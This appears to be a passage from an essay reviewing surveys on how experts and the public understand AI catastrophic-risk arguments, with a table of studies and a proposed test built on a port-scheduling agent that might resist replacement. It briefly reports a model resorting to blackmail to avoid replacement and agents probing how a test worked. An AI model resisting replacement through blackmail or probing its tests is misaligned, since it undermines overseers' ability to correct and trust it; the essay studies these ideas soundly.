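The wording of the question affects experts' answers as well as the public's. UCL Centre for Responsible Innovation's *Are AI researchers concerned about the existential threat of AI?* asked over 4,000 AI researchers an open question about what worries them most, and its headline answer was that the existential threat isn't what concerns them. This doesn't contradict the median of 5%.

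Changing the size of the harm makes an even bigger difference. In the Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting Major Risks from AI*, based on a survey in May and June 2026, the median expert gave a 62% chance that an AI-driven event would kill at least 50 people or do $100 billion of damage by 2050. In MIT's *Prioritizing the risks from Artificial Intelligence*, experts gave 18 of 24 AI risks more than a 10% chance of a catastrophic outcome, and a collapse of privacy across a whole civilisation counted as catastrophic. Someone could therefore agree with the experts that catastrophe is fairly likely while thinking only of surveillance.

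### Concern, understanding and support for laws

The studies mostly measure concern or willingness to act. None of them tested whether people could follow the technical argument.

| Study | Concern | Understanding of the argument | Policy or action |
|---|---|---|---|
| Kestin and Soares | Estimated risk, before and after | Not tested | Whether the risk should be a global priority |
| Hoes and Gilardi | Ratings of several harms | Not tested | Petition and support for policies, in some experiments |
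| Trippenbach and colleagues | Not tested | Not tested | Which messages people found most compelling |
| Social Change Lab | Not the main outcome | Not tested | Willingness to act, and a petition |
| Engagious | Reactions to a script | Not tested | Support for six policies |
| Field | Agreement with statements | Familiarity with terms only | How soon to build very advanced AI |

Support for regulation doesn't seem to depend on the technical argument. In the first round of dial tests, participants backed all six policies whether or not they worried about catastrophe. These included a "kill switch" for use in a crisis and a duty to report incidents. In *Don’t Build An AI Safety Movement*, Leicht also thinks that general support for regulating AI doesn't come mainly from safety researchers' arguments. So campaigners may not have to explain instrumental convergence to get a law passed, but researchers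 can't infer from a poll showing support for that law how many people accept the argument.

*Understanding support for AI regulation* (2025), a survey analysis, found that people who were interested in AI and looked for information were more aware of EU rules. Support for legal requirements depended more on whether people thought current regulation went far enough. Telling people more about AI might therefore make them better informed without changing what they want from the government.

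Familiarity with a term is a poor measure of understanding. Only 21% of the experts knew "instrumental convergence" well, but 51% agreed that drives towards self-preservation and control will emerge in sufficiently advanced AI. Some of them had presumably worked out the idea without learning its name, and others may have been thinking of a film. After hearing about Hugging Face, people in the focus groups were more worried than before and brought up *Terminator* and *2001: A Space Odyssey*. But the agents had been trying to find out how a test worked, and comparing them to killer robots describes that poorly.

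Researchers could test understanding of the technical argument directly with two scenarios about the agent that works only to reduce delays at a port. Its replacement would cause more delays in one scenario and fewer in the other. According to the argument, the agent has a reason to resist only if its replacement would cause more delays. Someone who expects an AI to resent being replaced, or to fear death, would predict resistance in both scenarios. A well-informed person might do the same, because Claude Opus 4 resorted to blackmail even when its replacement shared its values. Researchers could therefore ask what follows from the agent's goal, rather than what a real system would do.

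They could put both versions to people before and after a talk like the one at Harvard, along with the usual question about probability. The two measures might well move in opposite directions. Suppose a woman arrives vaguely feeling that there is a 60% chance of AI taking over. She learns that the case depends on five premises, considers each one 80% likely if the earlier ones are true, and multiplies them to get about 33%. She now understands the argument much better, but the Harvard survey would have recorded only that her estimate fell.
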